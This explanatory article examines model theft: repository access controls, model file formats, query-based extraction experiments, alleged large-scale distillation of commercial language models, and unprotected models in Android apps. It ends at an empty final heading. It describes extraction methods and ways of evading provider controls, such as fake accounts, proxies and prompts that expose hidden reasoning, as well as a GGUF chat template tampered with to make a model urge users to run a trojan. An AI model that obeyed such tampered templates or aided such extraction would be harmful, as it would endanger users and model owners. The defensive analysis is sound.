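# Model-sharing platforms and model theft: how public repositories and file formats expose pre-trained models, and which access controls they lack

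## How pre-trained models are shared and what a model owner can lose

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to what the trainer wants. A large model has billions of weights. It also has an architecture, which specifies the calculations and their order. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and the original stays in place, so the owner may never notice.

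A pre-trained model is a network already trained on general data that others can reuse or adapt. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. For example, a hospital that wants to sort referral letters can start from a model that already handles English and train it only for the sorting. Many owners publish their weights for this purpose on platforms such as Hugging Face. A model released this way is an open-weight model, whether or not a licence restricts its use. Other owners keep their weights private and sell access to the model's answers.

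Model theft means obtaining or using a model's weights or behaviour without the owner's permission, so downloading a model that its owner chose to publish is not theft. Theft can harm both kinds of owner, and the platforms and file formats that make sharing easy contribute to it.

### Reuse and the growth of model repositories

People reuse models largely because training one is expensive. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 engineers recruited from among Hugging Face's most prolific uploaders. Three said they reuse models because they lack the computing power to train their own. Convenience was another reason, and one interviewee called the platform's models "plug and play".

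The research literature describes several kinds of reuse besides fine-tuning, such as shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware, using it to label data, and training a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Nearly all of the interviewees fine-tuned existing models or built new ones on top of them, and none mentioned distillation. Distillation still matters for theft because it also works on someone else's private model, as long as the thief can query it.

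Model sharing began informally. From 2014, Caffe, an image-recognition toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, had a Model Zoo, a wiki page where researchers listed trained models with links to the weights. Moving a Caffe model to another toolkit took work, however. In 2017 Facebook and Microsoft introduced ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an exchange format, which lets one program load a model file saved by another. ONNX also got its own model zoo. Google opened TensorFlow Hub in 2018 and Facebook opened PyTorch Hub in 2019, each mainly for models in the company's own toolkit.

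Platforms that store models and serve them for download are called model repositories. Hugging Face, which began in 2016 as a chatbot maker, runs the largest one. Any registered user can upload models to it, in many formats. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also uses "repository" for the version-controlled folder that holds a single model, and people measure the platform's size by counting these folders.

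In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues copied the histories of 63,182 pre-trained models on Hugging Face, which they estimated was fifty times the size of its nearest competitor. By July 2024, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face, 41,346 on the second-largest platform, 1,720 in the ONNX Model Zoo and 52 on PyTorch Hub. The latest figure is from Düzgün (2026), who scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for malware on 26 November 2026 for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, about 52 times the number four years earlier. These counts somewhat overstate how much the platform is used, since Jiang and colleagues showed that downloads fall steeply after the most popular models.

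Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) said the platform had more than 18 million users and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and every brand of chip. In late October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals. The sale still needs clearance from regulators, and the companies aim to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The buyer's identity may matter to anyone who keeps private weights on the platform, because Nvidia also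 publishes models, including more than 500 on Hugging Face.

### The case for open release

Huang's case for giving away models that cost so much to make is that startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch, which spreads leadership in AI more widely. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run these models and hopes to own the platform where they find them. But the engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed had no such stake, and those without their own computing power are the kind of people Huang says open models help. Another interviewee was unwilling to send a sensitive dataset to Hugging Face's hosted service. Downloading a model avoids that problem because the data can stay in-house.

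Openness also lets outsiders inspect models. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models from the platform and found 91 that carried malicious code, and Düzgün's scan covered every public model. Outsiders could not have done either with models available only through a company's interface. The same access lets researchers study how a model works internally or test it in ways its owner did not think of. But outsiders can learn little from published weights about the data and decisions behind them, and one of the interviewed engineers complained that most training logs are missing, which makes it hard to know what produced a given model.

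For an owner who wants a model widely used, I think these are good reasons to publish.

 They give nobody else a licence to publish weights that the owner meant to keep.

### From upload to download

An engineer needs an account to publish a model on Hugging Face, and their company will probably want an organisation page. An organisation can verify itself by showing that it controls a web domain, but verification is optional. Jiang and colleagues found in 2022 that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) were verified.

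To upload the model, the engineer's program presents an access token, a secret string that lets a program act as a user or organisation, and the platform checks that the account behind it may write to that repository. In 2022 any member with write permission could change any model their organisation owned, which Jiang and colleagues identified as a weakness. Hugging Face now sells finer controls to businesses. The engineer can also sign the upload cryptographically to show that it came from the person it names, but only 132 of the 63,182 repositories in the 2022 snapshot contained signed changes.

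Hugging Face then scans the uploaded files for known malware, for executable code in pickle files (a risky format), and for passwords and tokens that the uploader left in by accident. If it finds a password or token that still works, it emails the owner. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page describes a further check by the security firm JFrog. When a scan marks a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning and the platform advises the owner to remove the file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page.

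The scans miss some malicious models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Düzgün found five that people had downloaded 2,428 times, and that the platform disabled them only afterwards. For a model owner, the larger problem is that even a scanner that detected every virus and leaked password could not determine whether the uploader had trained the weights or had permission to publish them.

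The engineer then writes a model card, a page of documentation that usually names a licence, and decides who can see the repository. Only the owner and chosen colleagues can reach a private repository, while anyone can download files from a public one without an account. A third option is a gated model, which Hugging Face defines as a model whose author has enabled access requests. Users must log in and request access before they can download it. According to Hugging Face's instructions for gated datasets, requesters share their username and email address with the owner, who may ask for other details. The owner can have requests approved automatically, which makes the files available at once, or decide on them manually.

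As a last check, the downloader can request an exact version of the files by its commit hash, a code that identifies that version, to avoid getting any later changes. Once the files are on the downloader's disk, the platform has no further role.

### Inside a model file

The risky file type, pickle, is a general format for saving Python objects. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so an attacker can use a malicious model to take over a computer as soon as someone opens the file. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this.

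A safetensors file has a very plain construction. The first eight bytes hold a single whole number, the length of the header. The header follows, as text, with one entry for each tensor. (A tensor is a grid of numbers, and each layer of a network has one or more.) An entry gives the tensor's name, the type of number it contains, its shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. For a model with a single layer the header could look like this:

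```
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}}
```

"F16" means that each number takes up two bytes, so the layer ends at 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432. Everything after the header is raw numbers. To load the file, a program reads the length, reads the header and copies each stretch of bytes into memory. It never executes anything from the file. The loader also rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün notes, so an attacker cannot append a hidden program.

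The safetensors loader has no way to identify who is using it. The file's header has no field for an owner's key, a permitted user or an expiry date. An owner can put a name or a licence in an optional free-text entry, but the weights load regardless. The format was designed to protect people who download files from the people who upload them, and it does nothing to stop a dishonest downloader from stealing a model.

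Safetensors files contain only weights, so a thief also needs the architecture. This is usually easy to find, because a configuration file in the same folder normally names it and the code for common architectures is public. ONNX and GGUF files store the architecture along with the weights, so a thief doesn't have to find it separately. An ONNX file describes the network as a series of standard operations that any compatible program can run.

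GGUF is popular for running language models on personal computers. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, holding 2.56 petabytes, or about 11 gigabytes each. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors, some padding and the weights, in that order. The metadata can include an author and a licence, again as plain text. Programs that run GGUF files ignore anything after the last tensor, and the attackers in Düzgün's study hid a Windows trojan there. They then altered the file's chat template, the small script that prepares a conversation for the model, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the trojan and invite the user to run it. This weakness threatens the downloader's safety, while the owner's exposure to theft is the same with all three formats.

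An owner can encrypt a model file before sending it, but with ordinary tools the recipient has to decrypt the file before loading it, and then has an unencrypted copy. CryptoTensors, an encrypted model file format, is an attempt to solve this problem.

### Four questions about access

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what with a resource and stop everyone else. A mechanism can only stop people if it stands between them and the resource when they try to use it. For models, the word "access" often covers four questions that are better considered separately.

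A platform can control who downloads a model because every download passes through its servers, and private and gated repositories do restrict access. How well a gated repository protects a model depends on how carefully someone reviews the access requests. If approval is automatic, the owner gets a list of names and email addresses, but hardly anyone is turned away.

Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary model file can run it. The platform may have approved only one person's download, but the file will work equally well for that person's employer or for a stranger who finds it on a file-sharing network. An owner who keeps the weights private and lets customers send queries can check every request, and losing that ability is a large part of what an owner gives up by handing over the file.

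Owners set the terms for using a model through its licence, which may forbid commercial use or require credit but has no technical effect on the weights. Some owners train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove these safeguards after release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had done so. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones stayed up.

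Owners can withdraw access to a model on the platform. For gated collections, Hugging Face lets owners reject any user at any time, even one they had already approved, and an owner can also delete a repository. Both steps prevent further downloads from that source, but they do not affect copies that people have already saved to disk or uploaded again under another name. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, can cut off a customer immediately.

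### How owners lose

What an owner can lose depends on what they were trying to keep. An owner who has published a model can no longer keep it secret, but may still care about credit, payment or the licence conditions. A company can download the weights with permission, then fine-tune them and sell the result under a new name in breach of the licence. To object, the owner has to notice the derivative model (one made from another model's weights) and show where it came from.

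An owner who shares weights with a chosen group, such as academic researchers or early customers, relies on every member to keep them private. A single authorised recipient can post the files publicly, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. Download controls don't prevent this kind of leak, because the recipient had permission to obtain the weights. The loss is permanent in practice, because anyone who downloads the leaked files can share them again.

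Weights in a private repository are safer, as long as the platform stays secure and the owner's access tokens don't leak. Anyone who steals a token gets whatever permissions it carries, and Zhao and colleagues list leaked tokens among the ways attackers get into reputable accounts. Attackers can also target the platform itself, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Ordinary security measures such as short-lived tokens, narrow permissions, and scans for secrets in uploaded files address this kind of theft more directly than they address the other ways to lose a model.

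Finally, an owner can lose the value of a private model even if its weights never leak. In model stealing by queries, which is distillation without permission, an attacker sends inputs to the private model (the victim model) through its public interface, collects the answers and trains a copy (the thief model) to reproduce them. Download controls don't prevent this because the attacker never needs the model's files, so the owner can only monitor or limit the queries. Training a copy from scratch this way would take a great many queries, but the attacker can start instead from one of the millions of pre-trained networks on a public platform. The victim model may well have started as one of those networks too.

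## Using a public model to copy a private one

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, used image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, to measure how much starting from a public model helps a thief copy a private one. They concluded that a company makes its service easier to steal by building it on a powerful public model. Their experiments give good evidence that powerful public models help thieves. The evidence that building on such models makes a service easier to steal is weaker, because the private models built on them were also more accurate.

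### How a thief copies a service

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public network to recognise types of room and keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers pay for each photograph they upload and get back a label such as "kitchen".

An attacker opens an ordinary customer account, sends the company's model a few thousand photographs from a public collection and saves the labels it returns. The attacker then downloads a pre-trained network and fine-tunes it on those photographs and labels. Many of the photographs won't show a room, but their labels are still useful. If the company's model labels a dog "kitchen", the attacker wants the copy to do the same. The attacker pays no per-picture fee to use the copy, and can sell access to it or use it to search for pictures that fool the original.

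The thief model has its own weights, which may look nothing like the victim's, so researchers compare what the two models do. The main measure is agreement, the share of test images on which victim and thief give the same label:

agreement = test images on which the two labels match ÷ all test images

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. A perfect copy of a victim model with 80% accuracy would also have 80% accuracy, but its agreement would be 100% because it would repeat every mistake. Other researchers call agreement "fidelity" or "similarity", according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023).

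### Seven victims and four thieves

Raj and Varma built their victim models from seven public networks. Four were ResNets, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, and three were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. The smallest, ResNet-18, has 11 million weights and the largest, ViT-L/16, has 303 million. The ResNets were pre-trained on 1.2 million labelled images and the ViTs on 14 million, so the two groups differ in pre-training as well as design.

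The researchers fine-tuned each network on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene). In the main experiment they trained only the last layer of each victim model, a popular way to adapt a large model that takes little compute.

The researchers used four thief models: a ResNet-34, a ViT-B/16, a ViT-L/16 and a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text. Each thief model could send the victim model 5,000 images, picked at random from the public ImageNet collection. The victim model returned only its top label, without probabilities, as many real services do. The researchers used a tenth of the answers to tune the training and the rest to train the thief model.

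A ViT-L/16 thief model agreed more often with a ViT-L/16 victim than with a ResNet-18 victim on all three datasets. Agreement was 94.28% and 73.20% respectively on CIFAR-10, 60.52% and 40.22% on Indoor-67, and 62.94% and 46.23% on Caltech-256.

The choice of thief also affected agreement, even when the victim was the same. Against the ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, the CLIP thief reached 77.12% agreement and the ResNet-34 thief 64.53%. Against a ViT-B/16 victim on Indoor-67, a ViT-L/16 thief reached 46.79% and the ResNet-34 thief 25.44%. But when the victim was a small network, the ResNet-34 thief often matched or beat the ViTs on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256.

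The researchers also varied the number of queries from 2,000 to 20,000 on Indoor-67 and tried two more sophisticated ways of choosing the images. The ViT victims remained easier to copy throughout, and extra queries helped the attack more against them than against the ResNets.

### Accurate victims and high agreement

Two models that are both nearly always right will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has copied the other. The ViT-L/16 victim was wrong on 2.39% of the CIFAR-10 test images and its thief on 5.47%. Even if they never erred on the same image, they could disagree on at most 7.86% of images, so their agreement had to be at least 92.14%. The same sum gives a minimum for every victim:

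| Victim (CIFAR-10, last layer trained) | Victim accuracy | Thief accuracy | Agreement | Minimum agreement given both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% | 63.71% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 88.92% | 77.85% | 70.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 81.17% | 71.56% | 61.41% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 83.92% | 75.39% | 68.56% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 90.49% | 82.31% | 76.87% |
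| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 93.79% | 91.10% | 87.91% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% | 92.14% |

Agreement differs by 21 points between the ResNet-18 and ViT-L/16 victim models, while the minimum differs by 28, so accuracy alone could explain the entire gap in agreement.

A second experiment comes closer to a fair test. Raj and Varma trained all the layers of the victims instead of only the last, which brought the ResNets up to the level of the ViTs on CIFAR-10: every victim was now between 96% and 99% accurate. There was no ViT-L/16 victim this time, so the headline comparison has no direct counterpart. Averaging over the four ResNets and the two smaller ViTs gives this picture:

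| Average agreement with a ViT-L/16 thief | ResNets, last layer trained | ViTs, last layer trained | ResNets, all layers trained | ViTs, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Indoor-67 | 40.3% | 48.2% | 45.1% | 55.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 59.6% |

The gap disappeared on CIFAR-10. It did not narrow on the other two datasets, but there the ViT victims were still more accurate than the ResNets. On Caltech-256, the fully trained ViT-B/16 was the most accurate victim, at 95.14%, yet the thief's copy agreed with it less often (56.98%) than with the ResNet-101 (61.67%).

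One result does favour the original claim. In a supplementary experiment, the victim and thief always started from the same public network. On Indoor-67, the CLIP pair reached 69.70% agreement and the ViT-L/16 pair 58.51%, even though the CLIP victim was less accurate than the ViT-L/16 victim. Something about the shared starting point seems to matter besides accuracy. Small differences deserve little weight, though, because the main experiment also paired a ViT-L/16 victim with a ViT-L/16 thief, and its figures differed by up to two points.

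The paper advises owners to weigh accuracy against protection from theft. Giving up accuracy for protection looks like a bad choice for most companies. An owner who chose ResNet-18 over ViT-L/16 for the CIFAR-10 task would give customers a model that is wrong on 19% of images instead of 2%, and the thief would still get a copy slightly more accurate than the original.

### What the thief could do without the victim

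On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/16 thief was more accurate than four of the seven victims and beat the ResNet-34 by seven points, so some of its accuracy must have come from somewhere other than the models it copied. Raj and Varma offer an explanation based on plots of how the public networks represent CIFAR-10 pictures before any training on that dataset. The larger ViTs already sort the pictures into well-separated clusters, so the thief has little left to learn except which label goes with each cluster.

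An attacker might learn that without sending the victim a single query. They could label a few hundred pictures by hand, use a public dataset with suitable labels, or use CLIP to compare each picture with the names of the ten classes. Raj and Varma report no thief model trained in any of these ways, so there is no baseline for working out how much of the 94.28% came from the victim. It may be very little, since the ten classes are everyday objects.

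Indoor-67 gives better evidence of copying. Two models agree on an image when both are right or both make the same mistake. Both cannot be right more often than the thief is, so any agreement above the thief's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. For the ResNet-50 victim, agreement was 44.70% and the thief's accuracy was 34.10%, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least 10.6% of the test images. Some of these are probably confusions that any model would make, such as mistaking one kind of shop for another. But the thief's last layer was trained on this victim's answers, including the wrong ones, so it seems likely that many of the shared mistakes were copied.

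The Indoor-67 copies also performed poorly. A copy made by querying a ViT-L/16 victim classified 59.03% of images correctly, compared with 87.39% for the victim. This kind of copying therefore probably most threatens owners whose labels are hard to get elsewhere, such as a firm that paid specialists to annotate its images, although querying with 5,000 random photographs is not enough to reproduce the full accuracy of such an owner's model.

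### The precedent in language models

An older experiment tested the opposite case, a thief that sends queries but has no pre-trained model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues made the victim models by fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly, for four tasks. They then made the thief models by fine-tuning another copy of BERT on the victims' answers.

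The researchers' queries were often gibberish. One began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and the victim model, which classifies text as positive or negative, rated it 76.54% likely to be negative. A copy trained on 67,349 such answers classified 90.1% of real texts correctly, against 93.1% for the victim model. Using sentences from Wikipedia as queries raised the copy's accuracy to 91.4%. The researchers estimated the cost at $62.35, based on Google's prices for a similar service. A tenth of the queries, costing about $6, still gave 89.6% accuracy.

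For question answering, the researchers scored models from 0 to 100 by how far their answers overlapped with the correct ones. The victim scored 90.6, and a BERT thief trained on the victim's answers to nonsensical questions about Wikipedia paragraphs scored 86.1. The score fell to 58.9 when they replaced the thief with QANet, a network without BERT's general training in language. QANet scored 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions, so the thief needed a good pre-trained model mainly to learn from nonsensical ones. XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, scored 89.2 as a thief with the same nonsensical questions and answers, although the victim was still BERT.

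So a thief doesn't need to know which public model the victim came from. Starting from the same one helps a little, but Krishna and colleagues got better results from the larger version of BERT even when the victim was built on the smaller one. The thief gets a model with the skill that customers pay for, but not an exact copy. On the nonsensical Wikipedia questions, the copied question-answering model's answers scored 59.2 out of 100 for overlap with the victim's.

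### Distillation of commercial language models

Today's language models return essays, programs and chains of reasoning, which carry far more information than a label. A developer can collect these answers and use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

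Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. American companies say that Chinese rivals have broken such terms on a large scale. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used for 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The Alibaba figure is almost 6,000 times the number of queries each thief made in the image experiments.

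On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that each had allegedly distilled. Moonshot allegedly used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers that strip out customer details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. They believe the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction.

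Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek's list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and run, so training on its output differs from evading the controls on a private model. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the lists with caution.

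The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique and said that some US firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models themselves, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The comparison is fair with respect to the technique, but many of the Chinese models are open-weight, and a company that distils one within its licence has the owner's permission, which is in dispute in the American cases.

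None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Two days after the advisory, Stan noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) that neither the Foreign Ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had rebutted any specific allegation. Their silence proves little, since lawyers might advise it whether or not the allegations are true. Stronger evidence comes from Alibaba's own researchers, who described in April 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, as AsiaOne reports. Their paper confirms that the practice existed at Alibaba, though not that the company used fake accounts or anything like 29 million exchanges.

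People who accept that distillation took place still disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains. The advisory calls it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the American security firm CrowdStrike and no defender of the Chinese companies, as calling it "part of the reason" for their progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

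The number of exchanges cannot show how much the American answers contributed to Kimi K3, because a million repetitive answers may teach a model less than a few thousand good ones. A better test would compare Kimi K3 with a version trained in the same way without those answers. Only Moonshot could run this control, which the image experiments also lack. Until it does, "one factor" is the safer description. That description is consistent with the Reuters review, which says that distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for powerful chips.

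### What a service provider can do

The owner of a hosted model handles every query, and can refuse or limit queries and change or mark the answers. Oliynyk and colleagues divide the defences into those that detect an attack and those that prevent it or make it less effective. They warn that attackers can fool many of these defences and that others work only under particular conditions.

A provider can reveal less in each answer, but this gives image and text classifiers almost no protection. Raj and Varma trained their copies on labels alone, and when Krishna and colleagues withheld the probabilities, the accuracy of their copied sentiment classifier fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. Providers of language models can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning. The Next Web reports that the advisory describes prompts designed to make a model write out that hidden reasoning.

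Providers can also look for suspicious queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished real questions from nonsensical ones with about 99% accuracy, and proposed that the service give random answers to the nonsensical ones. The detector would not have caught the image thieves, who sent ordinary photographs. Query volume is a better clue, but attackers can spread their queries across many accounts. The 29 million exchanges in Anthropic's June accusation come to about 1,160 per account over a period of weeks, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. The agencies therefore advise American companies to share what they know about accounts and networks, so that they can detect a campaign spread over several providers.

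They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the collected data less useful. The Next Web points out that an honest customer who falls under suspicion will also get worse answers, with no way of knowing. Distillers may fare better than that customer because, according to the advisory, they use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Finally, a provider can mark its answers so that it can later identify a copy. Krishna and colleagues returned a wrong answer to one query in a thousand and recorded these errors. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a copy trained only on the returned labels, with ten passes through the data, reproduced 94.6% of the planted errors, compared with 1.0% for a copy trained on unaltered answers. But the provider must be able to query the suspected copy, and a thief who expects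 the marking can remove the errors by fine-tuning on fresh queries.

Providers can put a statistical watermark in the text their models generate. In a common version, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each word, and the model slightly favours green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, 200 words of ordinary text will contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. A model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference, and the provider can test that model's output for it. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared many such schemes and concluded that they were not ready for use because they make the answers worse. They add that OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but withheld it, partly out of concern that people would use the service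 less.

### Why a repository cannot help

A repository is involved in only one step of this attack, the download of a public model, which that model's owner permits. The attacker queries the victim's servers and trains the copy on their own computer. The platform cannot tell whether someone downloading a model will use it to copy a private one or for a legitimate purpose.

Restricting access to the public model would do little to prevent this kind of theft. The model's owner is not the victim and usually has no reason to refuse anyone, and a thief's access request would look like any other. A thief could also find another public model elsewhere. Raj and Varma took their starting weights from two public libraries, PyTorch Hub and timm, and Hugging Face offers millions of alternatives. Public models also help attackers who target models inside phone apps, though in that case the private weights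 are already on the attacker's device.

If the thief uploads the finished copy to a model-sharing platform, the platform's scans cannot detect whose model's answers the copy was trained on. The victim would have to prove where the copy came from before the platform had any grounds to remove it.

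## Android apps that contain models built on public ones

Many phone apps run their models on the phone itself, which lets them work offline, respond faster and keep the user's photographs private. The developer also needs fewer servers. But every customer legitimately receives a copy of the weights, which a competitor can steal by building them into another product.

Two studies from 2020 and 2021 found that many developers had left the models in their Android apps unencrypted. About half of the models in one sample closely resembled a public network. Apple now offers encryption that makes a model's weights much harder to copy, but anyone holding the phone can still run the model.

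### Unprotected models in three app stores

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. It found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) stored them without encryption. Anyone who could unpack an app's installation file could copy its unencrypted models.

The researchers' program searched apps for machine-learning software and likely model files, then checked for encryption by measuring how random each file's bytes were, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. It missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain models, so the true number of apps with models was probably higher than it found.

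The share of these apps with encrypted models was 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, 59% on Tencent My App and 26% on Google Play. Many of the Chinese apps used face-recognition software from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, which have more reason than most developers to protect their models.

Encryption often failed to protect models because a decrypted copy sits in the phone's memory while the model runs. Sun and colleagues picked 82 protected apps, got the AI feature to run in 29, and recovered models from 18. (The paper reports this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.) That is only 22% of the 82, but many of the other apps did not yield models for reasons unrelated to encryption. For instance, some loan apps required a local bank account to use the feature, which a determined thief could presumably get.

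One recovered model could expose many apps, because developers bought from the same suppliers. The 18 successes affected 347 apps in all.

Stealing a model could save a lot of money. Face++, another supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its software offline on any number of devices. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a model costs $772,040, including $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year. A developer who fine-tunes a public network may spend far less.

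The researchers warned 12 large companies whose models had leaked. Of the five that replied, two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

### Files that run outside their app

Sun and colleagues report that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models that an attacker could use directly. A standard format makes this possible. TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, stores the architecture and weights in one file, usually with a version mark such as "TFL3", and Google publishes the layout. This lets a developer ship one file to thousands of kinds of phone, but it also lets a thief recognise the file, open it and run it on a laptop. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a later tool, DeMistify, that automatically extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them.

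Some developers avoid standard model files. Mace, a framework from the phone maker Xiaomi, can turn a model into program code, and several suppliers use their own formats. This slows a thief down, but someone who cannot read the model may still be able to reuse it whole. One malware-detection app left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of features that the model takes as input. The model was useless without the list, but the researchers recovered both.

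### Matching app models to TensorFlow Hub

In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) investigated where the models in Android apps came from. They collected 62,822 Google Play apps in categories that often involve images, such as photography and shopping, and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. They used two measures to compare these models with one another and with the public models on TensorFlow Hub.

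Structural similarity treats a model as a list of layers, each with a name, a shape and a type of number. The researchers looked for the longest sequence of layers that appears in the same order in both models:

structural similarity = 2 × layers in the shared sequence ÷ total layers in the two models

If a public model has 66 layers, an app's model has 67 and they share 65, the score is 130 ÷ 133, or 98%.

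For pairs that scored at least 80%, the researchers also compared the weights:

parametric similarity = longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights ÷ layers compared

A developer who retrains the last six layers of a 66-layer model leaves 60 unchanged layers in a row, which scores 91%. Changing only the 33rd layer would leave 65 layers intact but cut the score to 50%, because the longest unchanged run would be 33 layers. The measure therefore works best for the most common kind of fine-tuning, which changes only the last layers.

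Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision toolkit. A developer who ships one of these copies has no secret model to protect, so a count of unencrypted models overstates the number of owners at risk. Sun and colleagues' 41% probably includes some apps that contain such copies.

Of the other 85 models, 43 (51%) were at least 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub. Nearly half of the 43 matched MobileNet, a small image network that Google designed for phones. No text or speech model had a close match. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the share as 61.18%, which would be 52 of the 85. Since 52 is also the number of models that resembled those in other apps, the two results were probably mixed up.

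A matching structure is weak evidence that a model was built on a public one, because a developer can train a MobileNet from scratch. Identical weights are much stronger evidence, since two separate training runs would not produce the same weights. Only six of the 43 models had a parametric similarity above 95%.

The researchers also found seven pairs of identical models in different apps. The comparison cannot show whether both developers in a pair used the same public model or one took it from the other's app.

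### How a public ancestor weakens a private model

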